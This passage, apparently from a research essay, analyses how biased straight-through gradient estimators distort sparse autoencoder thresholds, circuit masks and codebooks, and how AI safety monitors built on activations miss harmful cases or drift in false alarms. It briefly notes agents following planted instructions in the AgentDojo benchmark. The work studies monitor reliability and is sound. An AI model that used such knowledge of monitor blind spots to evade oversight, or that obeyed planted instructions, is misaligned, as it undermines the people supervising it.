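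The L0 that designers choose probably matters far more than the bias. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 is about 200 to 250, based partly on how well a few latents can predict labelled properties of text. Most public autoencoders in their survey have an L0 below 100, less than half that estimate. By comparison, the overly wide window in the worked example reduced a latent's activity by only a few percent.

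It also matters whether L0 falls or rises to its final value during training. An autoencoder whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. In the published JumpReLU recipes, L0 falls, because training starts with many latents active and little or no penalty. DeepMind increased λ over the first 10,000 steps in 2024 and over 50,000 steps for Gemma Scope 2, and Anthropic increases it throughout training. Starting this way helps protect against the bias, which is largest relative to the signal when thresholds are small.

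*Sparse but Wrong* also contains the result that seems most favourable to the STE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the same artificial data with Anthropic's method, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ, which they see as a strength of the method. On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU also did much better than BatchTopK at predicting labelled properties when L0 was high. They suggest that JumpReLU benefits from a separate threshold for each latent and from a gradient that lets the thresholds and the other parameters adjust to one another.

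The first result may have a simpler explanation. When features are orthogonal, most of a good latent's pre-activations are close to either zero or the feature's usual size. A larger λ moves the threshold within the gap between these values, where there are few examples, so L0 barely changes. The formula for the expected loss predicts this for any method that places thresholds well, whether or not the encoder receives a boundary term.

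The Gemma 2 2B comparison changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of the STE. Besides training its thresholds with an STE, JumpReLU differs from BatchTopK in architecture, because it has a threshold for each latent instead of one for all of them, and in objective, because it has the tanh penalty. The role of the encoder gradient is especially unclear, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, like Anthropic, describe a gradient that reaches every parameter but give a pseudo-derivative only for the threshold. Training the same JumpReLU autoencoder with and without the encoder's boundary term would isolate that gradient's effect.

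## Can circuit masks and codebooks learned this way be trusted?

A circuit mask is easier to check than an autoencoder's thresholds. Once training has picked a set of nodes, we can freeze all the others and measure how well the model still does the task. Because this test, called ablation, uses no gradients, a biased gradient can't distort the result for the circuit that was found, though it can make the search miss a smaller one. However, ablation is easier to pass than it looks, for reasons that have little to do with the estimator.

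### Learning a mask step by step

Gao and colleagues give each node a mask parameter, which a step function converts to on or off. By default, the parameters start slightly above zero, so training begins with the nodes on. After every training step, they clamp the parameters to the range from −1 to 1. The loss is the task cross-entropy plus a small penalty for every node kept. The backward pass uses the sigmoid derivative in place of the step function's, which they call a biased approximation.

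If x is a node's normal activation, x̄ its average and m its switch, the masked node outputs mx + (1 − m)x̄. The derivative of the loss with respect to m is the derivative with respect to this output, multiplied by x − x̄. This gives a linear estimate of the effect of flipping the switch, with the same curvature error as the STE for a single random unit. The penalty per node pushes all the parameters down at similar rates, because at the default steepness the sigmoid derivative only varies between 0.25 at zero and 0.20 at the ends of the clamped range. A node tends to stay on if its estimated benefit exceeds the penalty.

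The number of nodes left at the end can differ substantially from the number needed. Gao and colleagues therefore use bisection to find the circuit size that gives a task loss of exactly 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right completion. They also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output because pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

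They found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than attribution-based pruning, which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the loss and keeps the top ones. This makes sense if nodes interact, because mask training keeps updating its estimates as other nodes switch off. But the learned masks were also heavily tuned. For each combination of model and task, an automatic search tried 256 sets of training settings, and the early ones gave poor results.

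### How much the search misses

Even an exact gradient could miss the smallest circuit. Suppose a task needs two nodes together, so that the loss is 1 − m₁m₂, where each switch m is 1 if its node is on and 0 if it is off. When both nodes are off, the gradient for each switch is zero, so the penalty per node keeps them off, even though turning both on would reduce the loss to zero. The STE has no curvature error here because the loss is linear in each switch, but the search still fails because the gradient is computed for each switch separately.

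*Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) gives a measure of the shortfall. Zhang used the same kind of mask on DeiT-III, an image classifier with 74,160 maskable nodes, and on versions of it with up to 90% of the weights removed. Each mask was for one of 100 classes and had to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belonged to that class. Across the models, the learned masks matched the model's decision on 89.4% to 90.2% of images. Random masks with the same number of nodes at each location matched it on at most 67.9%.

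So the masks had found real structure, but often not the smallest circuit. Zhang trimmed circuits containing about 15% of the nodes by removing the nodes with the lowest mask parameters first. Training again with twice the penalty per node gave equally faithful circuits with 7.3 percentage points fewer nodes than the trimmed ones. Gao and colleagues' final search for an exact size may have a similar weakness if it relies on the order of the mask parameters.

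These errors can also distort comparisons between models. When Zhang showed the training images sorted by class, circuits in the 90%-pruned model were 6.1 percentage points larger than those in the original. With shuffled images, the gap was 1.5 points. In Gao and colleagues' main comparison, circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Search error alone probably can't explain a difference that large, but it could explain one of 10% or 20%.

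The learned circuit also varies between runs. Two of Zhang's runs with the same image order produced circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes in either circuit were in both. A node's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Random masks in place of a biased gradient

Another approach changes the objective so that it has a true gradient. Louizos and colleagues' Hard Concrete distribution makes each switch random, and training minimises the expected loss over these random masks. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use it to find circuits in GPT-2 at several levels at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons. For each switch, the computer draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and calculates

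s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here α is the trainable parameter and β = 0.66. Stretching s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 before clipping it makes exact zeros and ones possible. With log α = 0, the switch is exactly 0 on 17% of draws, exactly 1 on another 17%, and in between on the rest. For a fixed u, m changes continuously with α, so ordinary back-propagation gives an unbiased gradient of the expected loss. The size penalty needs no pseudo-derivative either, because the chance that a switch is above zero has a simple formula, σ(log α + 1.58).

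The drawback of random, often fractional switches is that they must be turned into a fixed circuit after training. Haider and colleagues keep a node if log α is above −1.58, meaning its switch was above zero on more than half of the draws. A node with log α = −1 is therefore kept, although its switch was fully on only 7% of the time during training and averaged about 0.29. The final circuit uses that node at more than three times its average strength, while other nodes go from a small average contribution to none. If many switches are still undecided when training stops, the rounded circuit may behave quite differently from the mixture that training optimised. Surrogate-gradient masks avoid this mismatch because every forward pass already uses a hard mask.

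A circuit can be accurate despite the rounding gap. On a task where GPT-2 must identify which of two people received something, Haider and colleagues' circuit dropped half of the MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers) and 76% of the attention heads, and was right 95.8% of the time. Its output probabilities had a divergence of 0.47 from the full model's, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning, an earlier method. But Edge Pruning kept every MLP block, so the difference could come from the smaller circuit instead of the rounding.

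### Passing the test with the wrong circuit

A more serious problem is that a small circuit can do the task in a way that the full model doesn't. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated Gao and colleagues' pruning and then tried it on a nonsense task. In prompts where the next word should be "he" or "she", the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, but was still tiny.

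In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Every training prompt paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it can't have relied on the same shortcut.

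Drori froze the removed nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that averages give more faithful circuits, but circuits found with averages can still be unfaithful. Zhang used averages when training masks to make the image classifier label images of one class as a different, unrelated class. These masks worked on 92.9% of new images with 19% of the nodes. With randomly assigned labels they stayed near chance, so their success wasn't simply due to memorisation. The masks had combined existing parts of the model into a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

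Normalisation layers make this easier. They rescale activations to a standard size, so they amplify the few remaining contributions when most nodes are frozen and the total signal shrinks. Preventing this rescaling made Drori's circuits much larger and reduced the accuracy of Zhang's label-trained masks on the original model by 22.6 percentage points.

None of this depends on the bias of the pseudo-derivative. The mask optimises task loss and size, and an unfaithful circuit can score well on both. A better estimator might even find such circuits more often. Several changes to the objective or the ablation should help more:

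- Zhang trains masks to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so a circuit gains nothing by doing better than the model.
- Haider and colleagues replace a removed node's activation with its value on a similar prompt that has a different answer, which feeds the circuit misleading information instead of a neutral average.
- A reader of Drori's post, who had seen similar effects in other work, suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination of removals.

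The best evidence for a circuit comes from tests that the search did not optimise for. Gao and colleagues checked that freezing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task. They also worked out by hand how one circuit counts nested brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would inflate it. Both kinds of input caused errors in the full, unpruned model.

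Zhang tested the circuits by removing weights from the image classifier and then restoring some of them. Removing 70% of the weights without retraining reduced average accuracy on the 100 classes to 70%. Restoring the removed weights within a class's own circuit, about 3.6% of the weights in the model's main layers, raised accuracy to 84%. A stricter comparison restored equal numbers of similarly ranked weights inside and outside the circuit. Those inside undid 94% of the damage, compared with 8% for those outside, and did better for all 100 classes.

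Tests like these can support the claim that a circuit matters to the model, but they can't show that it is the smallest possible circuit or that the model has no other route to the same answer. A biased gradient puts those last two claims in doubt because they depend on how thorough the search was.

### Codebooks and their unused codes

With a codebook, the network replaces an activation vector e with the nearest vector q from a learned list and passes only q to the next layer. The backward pass usually uses the identity STE, which copies the gradient at q back to e unchanged. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* that every activation assigned to the same q then receives the same gradient, no matter how far it is from q.

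*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh et al., 2023) shows that if the later layers are smooth, the gap between this gradient and that of the same network without a codebook is at most proportional to the distance between e and q. The gap also shrinks when the network uses only a few codes, because the encoder can easily learn to output those, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

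This failure, called codebook collapse, is caused partly by the copied gradient and partly by updating only the chosen codes. As the encoder's activations drift during training, the chosen codes follow them and the others stay behind, becoming even less likely to be the nearest. In an image classifier with 1,024 randomly initialized codes, Huh and colleagues found only 6.8% of the codes in use. Replacing any code that had gone unused for 20 steps with a randomly chosen activation raised this to 99.9%, and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.6%.

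Huh and colleagues think this treats the symptom, and they propose two other repairs. The first gives all the codes a shared shift and scale, so unused codes move with the rest. The second alternates between moving the codes closer to the activations and training the network on its task. This keeps e and q close, which reduces the straight-through error. The table shows accuracy on 100 classes of photographs, with the effective number of codes in use in brackets.

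| Network | Standard training | Shared shift and scale | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.2% (11) | 55.7% (648) | 52.8% (66) |
| ResNet-18 | 64.1% (32) | 70.4% (300) | 67.5% (54) |
| Small vision transformer | 48.6% (113) | 52.8% (299) | 53.1% (96) |

In the vision transformer, alternating updates raised accuracy by 4.5 points while the number of codes in use fell slightly. This suggests that the straight-through error does harm independently of collapse. *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025) also treats the error as a separate problem, and illustrates it with a toy example in which e and q spiral instead of moving directly to their target.

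Fifty and colleagues change the copied gradient with a "rotation trick". It treats replacing e with q as a rotation and a rescaling, and applies the reverse rotation to the gradient in the backward pass. The gradient then makes the same angle with e as it did with q, so activations that share a code can receive different updates and move apart. In one image model, codebook use rose from 2% to 27%, and the reconstruction FID (an error score where lower is better) fell from 5.0 to 1.1. The team also tried computing the exact gradient at e, as if the codebook weren't there, but it performed poorly. One likely reason is that this gradient trains the encoder for a network without a codebook, while the decoder trains with one. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) still describes codebook collapse as a longstanding challenge, especially for large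 codebooks.

An unused code wastes capacity but can't mislead anyone interpreting the model, since it never affects the output. The greater risk is that each code still in use has to cover several concepts. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks throughout small language models and continued training with the STE, replacing each activation with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. One model learned to predict sequences generated by a simple machine with 100 states, and some of its codes identified a single state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When they swapped the active codes in the MLP layers for those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. Swapping the codes in only one of those layers had much less effect.

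This test avoids the main weakness of circuit masks because the codebook is part of the network and its codes are used in every prediction. But retraining with codebooks changes the network. With eight codes per attention head, a language model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did as well as the codebook model. The codes may therefore describe the retrained model accurately but omit part of what the original computed.

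## What do the biases mean for monitors with thresholds?

For an activation monitor, the effect of a biased gradient depends on which thresholds, if any, the developer trained with it. There are three main designs:

- The developer trains the score with a smooth loss and then sets the alarm threshold on held-out data. No gradient passes through the threshold, so estimator bias can't move it.
- The monitor computes its score from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, whose own thresholds came from a straight-through estimator. A latent threshold that is too high turns weak activations into zeros before they reach the monitor.
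- The developer trains the alarm threshold together with the score. Any error in the threshold then directly changes how often the monitor raises false alarms and misses harmful cases.

### Thresholds set after training

The Gemini probes described earlier are of the first kind. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

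*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at Anthropic, which sets thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The final system screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. In a trial on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

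A threshold set this way can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to gradients, such as a shortage of harmless examples. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao calculates that the developer needs 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a limit of 1%. The rate also depends on what counts as a case. If a monitor checks ten independent steps of a harmless task and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

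Another reason is that the data change. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter planted instructions, Gao found that thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold from one dataset doesn't transfer to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of very long ones at the same threshold. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 9% of the short prompts and 3% of the very long ones.

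The monitored model can change too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version while keeping the probe and threshold fixed. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores followed a bell curve whose width didn't change, that rise would correspond to a shift of 1.3 standard deviations.

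These changes barely affected AUROC, a common measure of monitor quality, which differed by at most 0.0058 in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it stays the same if every score moves by the same amount. In all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, scoring harmless prompts with the new model and setting a new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

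### Training the alarm threshold with the score

None of these monitors trains its alarm threshold by gradient descent, so we have to calculate how much doing so would hurt performance. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1.0% of harmless cases and misses 25% of harmful ones. The table shows how these error rates change when training sets a different threshold.

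| Threshold | Shift | False alarms | Missed harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | −0.5 | 3.4% | 12% |
| 2.13 | −0.2 | 1.7% | 19% |
| 2.33 | 0 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 2.53 | +0.2 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 2.83 | +0.5 | 0.2% | 43% |

For small shifts, each error rate changes by about the size of the shift times the density of that group's scores at the threshold. At 2.33, the density is 0.32 for harmful cases and 0.026 for harmless ones. A shift of 0.2 should therefore raise the miss rate by about 6.4 percentage points and lower the false-alarm rate by about 0.5 points, close to the exact changes of 6.8 and 0.4. A strict limit on false alarms puts the threshold far out in the tail of the harmless scores, which can be near the peak of the harmful scores. A developer who watched only the false-alarm rate would see a small improvement while the monitor missed many more harmful cases.

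The size of the shift depends on the pseudo-derivative. Suppose that each false alarm and each miss has a fixed weight in the loss, and that these weights make 2.33 the best threshold. A rectangular window 1.7 standard deviations wide shifts the threshold by 0.2, while a window 0.5 standard deviations wide shifts it by less than 0.02. The identity STE has no window, so every harmless example pushes the threshold up by the same amount, however low its score, and every harmful example pushes it down by the same amount, however high its score. For 2.33 to be the best threshold, the harmless examples must carry about 12 times the total weight of the harmful ones. The net push is therefore always upward, and if the scores stay fixed, the threshold rises until the monitor never raises an alarm.

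A narrow window avoids this but makes the threshold fluctuate when harmful examples are rare. Suppose one training example in 10,000 is harmful, the window is 0.1 wide and each batch has 1,000 examples. At a threshold of 2.33, the window contains between two and three harmless examples per batch but a harmful one only about once every 300 batches. Under plain gradient descent, the threshold rises slowly until a harmful example falls in the window, then drops sharply, because a miss is weighted about 830 times as heavily as a false alarm in this example. The updates balance on average, but the final threshold depends on how recently a harmful example fell in the window.

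A flat or misleading gradient can also make a thresholded detector look more robust in gradient-based tests than it is.

### Weak activations that never reach the monitor

In a monitor built on autoencoder latents, the thresholds that matter are the latents' own, which apply before the monitor computes its score. If a latent's threshold sets a weak activation to zero, adjusting the alarm threshold can't recover it.

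*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a logistic regression on SAE latents as its monitor, with a separate alarm threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation prompts. This calibration keeps false alarms near their target on similar prompts even if some latent thresholds are wrong. Errors in the latent thresholds would instead lead the monitor to miss harmful prompts, and these misses are harder to count because counting them requires labelled harmful examples.

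Even training with an exact gradient would zero out some weak activations, because the autoencoder's sparsity penalty outweighs the benefit of keeping them. In the earlier one-latent example with a penalty of 0.04, the best threshold was 0.2, so the latent discards anything weaker. Estimator bias only moves this threshold. As with alarm thresholds, the extra share of occurrences that the latent misses is approximately the density of the feature's strength at the threshold, multiplied by how far the threshold moves.

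The bias removes a larger share of detections for weakly expressed features. Suppose one feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another's between 0 and 0.25. With the same penalty, the best threshold for both is 0.2, and a window of 0.05 raises both thresholds to about 0.206. The strong feature's latent then detects 79.4% of occurrences instead of 80%, while the weak feature's latent detects 17.5% instead of 20%, losing an eighth of its detections.

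A narrower window reduces this displacement, but a rare feature then hardly ever falls inside it. If the weak feature occurs in one token in 100,000, it would fall inside DeepMind's window of 0.001 about 320 times in a training run of 8 billion tokens, or once every 6,100 batches. The bandwidth trade-off described earlier is therefore worst for rare, weak features. The problem wouldn't be visible in the total L0, because a latent this rare contributes almost nothing to it.

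Tokens that only resemble the feature can also outnumber real occurrences near the threshold, and training then raises the threshold to exclude them. This may be right for the autoencoder's loss, which weights every token equally, but wrong for a monitor whose operator would accept many false activations to catch one real case. Some of the mismatch between the trained threshold and the one the monitor needs would therefore remain even with a perfect gradient estimator.

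A latent can also fail to activate for a reason unrelated to where its threshold is set. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes "feature absorption", in which the sparsity incentive trains a general latent to stay off when a more specific one is on. A mathematics latent might stay off for a passage about algebra because an algebra latent already represents it. A monitor that relied on the mathematics latent would miss that passage even if the threshold had been trained with an exact gradient.

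### How well latents work as detectors

In most direct comparisons, a classifier trained on SAE latents does no better than one trained on the raw activations. One of the more favourable results for latents comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained logistic regressions to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or written in an encoding, the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

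Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This classifier performed about as well as those using latents or raw activations, so useful information had remained outside the latents. They attribute this to an L1 penalty, which shrinks active latents. A trained threshold probably wasn't the cause, because L1 autoencoders normally have no thresholds that need an STE.

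Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported less encouraging results in March 2025 with JumpReLU autoencoders whose thresholds they had trained with an STE. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts from new datasets with new ways of disguising the request. A linear probe on raw activations was almost perfect throughout. The best single latent couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could fit them, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

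The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this isn't a fair test of an autoencoder, because even one that decomposed the activations perfectly might not yield a small set of latents that generalises better than an ordinary probe. This is a good objection to the comparison with 20 latents, but it doesn't explain why linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the raw activations. Smith and colleagues didn't restrict the number of latents in that test, so the autoencoder must have lost relevant information. Displaced thresholds could have contributed, but so could the sparsity penalty or features missing from the dictionary.

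In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five standard methods on raw activations and then from the same five plus SAE probes. An SAE probe won on 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly when SAE probes were available. SAE probes also had no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

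In that study, autoencoders with a higher L0 gave better probes. This is consistent with weak activations carrying useful information, but a higher L0 also changes which features an autoencoder learns. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK autoencoders, which have no STE-trained thresholds, and report that the core results held. This suggests that the STE isn't the main reason SAE probes do poorly, but the two sets of autoencoders were also built for different language models.

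The earlier finding that JumpReLU reconstructs activations as well as TopK doesn't show that it performs as well on practical tasks. Reconstruction error may be a poor guide to that performance, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by the same research team.

A more recent experiment found smaller differences. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained monitors to label each token of a conversation with one of seven business topics. They used 1,500 JumpReLU latents from the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, 150 from each of ten layers. The table gives F1 scores for three kinds of small neural network on Gemma 3 4B, averaged over the topics.

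| Monitor | Latents with the largest total activation | Latents that best separate the topics | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 87.4 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Convolutional | 92.4 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Transformer | 91.8 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

With well-chosen latents, the recurrent and transformer monitors matched their raw-activation versions, and the convolutional one was two points behind. The choice of latents made a larger difference, up to nine points, and the estimator can't be the cause because both sets of latents came from the same autoencoders. The main benefit of using latents was that the monitors were smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for raw activations. But business topics are common and usually continue for many tokens, so these scores are weak evidence about rare features that are only weakly active.

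### The baselines have large errors too

Monitors that use raw activations avoid the autoencoder's thresholds but can still do badly. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested monitors on data unlike their training data. A classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard, an activation monitor, in every model they tried. Linear probes and small neural networks on the activations did about as well as classifiers that used general-purpose sentence embeddings.

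A monitor can rank cases well and still miss many of them once a threshold is set. Gao's monitor for high-stakes requests, which combined activations with visible text, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of those requests at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed a planted instruction at least once. Gao warns that 38 is below the minimum of 40 positive cases planned for that test, but the AUROC alone would still have been very misleading.

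Kramár and colleagues' results for Gemini are better. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on the test data. When prompted to classify the same requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% and the smaller Flash-Lite had 3.71%. The probe cost more than 10,000 times less to run than the language models. The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of requests to Flash.

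None of these studies isolates the effect of estimator bias on detection. Comparing latents with raw activations measures the effect of the whole autoencoder, including its dictionary and sparsity penalty. Kantamneni and colleagues' second set of experiments changes the language model as well as the type of autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark comes closest, but its comparison of JumpReLU with BatchTopK changes the activation function and the training objective along with the estimator.

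## How can the bias be measured and reduced?

Four tests can show whether estimator bias matters in a particular model. The fastest need one pass through held-out data, and the slowest needs a grid of full training runs.

### Comparing slopes on a fixed sample

The most direct way to measure the bias is to compare the estimator's average gradient with the slope of the expected loss, using the same large, fixed set of examples for both. The slope is approximately the true loss with a threshold at θ + h minus the true loss with that threshold at θ − h, divided by 2h.

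In the earlier one-latent example with a bandwidth of 0.05, training settles at a threshold of θ = 0.2063, where the estimated slope averages zero. With h = 0.01, the expected loss is 0.0347216 at θ + h and 0.0346693 at θ − h, so the true slope is about +0.0026 and the threshold is too high. The next table shows how many examples it takes for the gap between the two slopes to reach three times its standard error.

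| Bandwidth ε | True slope where training settles | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0026 | 47,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 6 million |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 6 billion |

The sample needed for the comparison grows as 1/ε³, because a smaller bandwidth ε reduces the bias and makes the training estimate noisier. At DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001, the comparison would need most of the 8 billion tokens in a full training run.

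Most of that noise comes from the training estimate. If training has converged, the estimate should average close to zero, so the tester can skip it and test only whether the true slope is zero. At ε = 0.05, this takes about 800 examples. That figure is optimistic because the effect of switching the latent depends only on z here. If the effect also varied between examples with a standard deviation of 0.04, the test would need about 100,000 examples, or 10 million if the latent also had a hundredth of the density at its threshold.

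Both losses must use the same examples, so that everything outside the interval from θ − h to θ + h cancels. With separate samples, the 800 would become about 900,000. The cancellation also means that testing a whole autoencoder takes little compute. Switching a latent on changes the loss by λ + z² − 2z(d·r), so one pass through the data gives the slope for every threshold.

The step h has to be chosen carefully. In *Differentiable Spike*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) estimated the gradient for the 54 first-layer weights of a small image classifier by moving each weight up and down by h and measuring the difference in loss. In an ordinary network, this estimate had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the back-propagated gradient at every step size. In a spiking network, its similarity to the surrogate gradient was about 0.8 with a step of 0.1 but close to zero with a step of 0.001. The smaller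 step doesn't necessarily give a better reference. Training directly on the loss differences reached 95.4% accuracy with a step of 0.1 but 91.9% with 0.001, probably because such a small change in a weight moves very few examples in a batch of 128 across a threshold.

This test changes one threshold at a time, with everything else fixed, so it can miss an improvement that requires several changes at once. It can detect the encoder gradient that DeepMind's recipe omits only if the tester also shifts the encoder weights. There are too many weights to test separately, so the tester would have to choose a few directions in which to shift them.

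### Cosine similarity on a small model

The tester can build a small version of a network with several layers of thresholds, using random units so that the expected loss has a true gradient. Shekhovtsov and colleagues give an efficient way to compute this gradient. A layer of five binary units has 32 possible states, so a 32 × 32 table of probabilities describes each step from one layer to the next. Multiplying these tables gives the exact gradient without listing all 32,768 states of a three-layer network. At 20 units per layer, each table would have about a trillion entries, so the tester would need an unbiased estimator instead, such as REINFORCE or the MuProp method of Gu and colleagues.

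An unbiased estimator is noisy, and noise in the reference gradient lowers the measured similarity. If the noise is as large as the true gradient, even a perfect estimate scores only 0.71. To correct for this, the tester can split the reference samples into two halves, average each half, and compute the similarity between the halves. Dividing the STE's similarity to one half by the square root of the similarity between the halves removes the effect of the noise, provided that the STE gradient is averaged over many draws.

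A high cosine similarity can hide errors in individual parameters. If 1,000 parameters have gradients of equal size and the STE gradient has the wrong sign for 50 of them, the cosine is still 0.90. Gygax and Zenke found such sign errors in a network with only a few units, so counting them in each layer is a useful additional check. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure errors in the gradient's length.

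Results from a small model may not carry over to the large one. The small model's units have more influence on each other, which tends to make the STE look worse, but it usually has fewer layers, which tends to make the STE look better. The noise also changes the objective, so the test provides little evidence about a network that will run without noise.

### Repeating the training

The third test is to train the model several times, for example with three bandwidths and three random seeds, and check which components reappear. For autoencoders, the tester matches each latent to the one with the most similar decoder direction in another run. Runs that differ only in seed provide the baseline. If 70% of latents have a close match when only the seed changes and 68% do when the bandwidth changes too, the bandwidth has little effect. If the second figure is 40%, many of the latents depend on the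 bandwidth.

For circuit masks, the baseline should also include the overlap expected by chance. Two random circuits that each keep 15% of the nodes would share about 8% of their combined nodes, so the 65% overlap between Zhang's runs is far above chance, although it leaves many nodes uncertain.

The runs need similar L0 values, because L0 affects which latents an autoencoder learns and how well it reconstructs. Baker and Li found a correlation of 0.75 between L0 and the variance explained across their JumpReLU runs. When they compared only runs with an L0 between 240 and 320, reconstruction no longer depended on how stable the choice of active latents was. Unstable latents are therefore a reason for caution in interpreting an autoencoder, but they don't necessarily mean it fits poorly.

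The bias in a JumpReLU threshold is roughly proportional to the bandwidth ε, so the tester can also correct it by training at two bandwidths and extrapolating to ε = 0. In the one-latent example, the threshold settles at 0.2129 with ε = 0.1 and at 0.2063 with ε = 0.05. Doubling the second number and subtracting the first gives 0.1998, close to the correct 0.2. This requires both runs to learn the same latent, and it roughly doubles the random error in the threshold.

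Nine runs take nine times as much compute as one, although a smaller dictionary or a shorter run may be enough. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths but report only that 0.001 worked well, not whether the same latents appeared each time. Repeating the run also can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as the missing encoder gradient.

### Re-setting thresholds by search

After training, the tester can freeze the encoder and decoder and search for better thresholds on held-out data. For each latent, they sort the examples by pre-activation and, starting from the largest, add up the effects of switching the latent on. The best threshold is where the running total is lowest. This example uses the one-latent model with a penalty of 0.04.

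| Pre-activation z | Change in loss if on | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.0825 | −0.0825 |
| 0.28 | −0.0384 | −0.1209 |
| 0.22 | −0.0084 | −0.1293 |
| 0.17 | +0.0111 | −0.1182 |
| 0.12 | +0.0256 | −0.0926 |

The best threshold is between 0.17 and 0.22. The search needs no gradient or bandwidth, and most of its computation is one pass through the data and a sort. Changing one threshold changes what the other latents need to explain, so the search should update a few latents at a time and repeat until the loss stops falling. The tester should then measure the improvement on a third set of data, because picking the best of many thresholds overfits, especially for rare latents.

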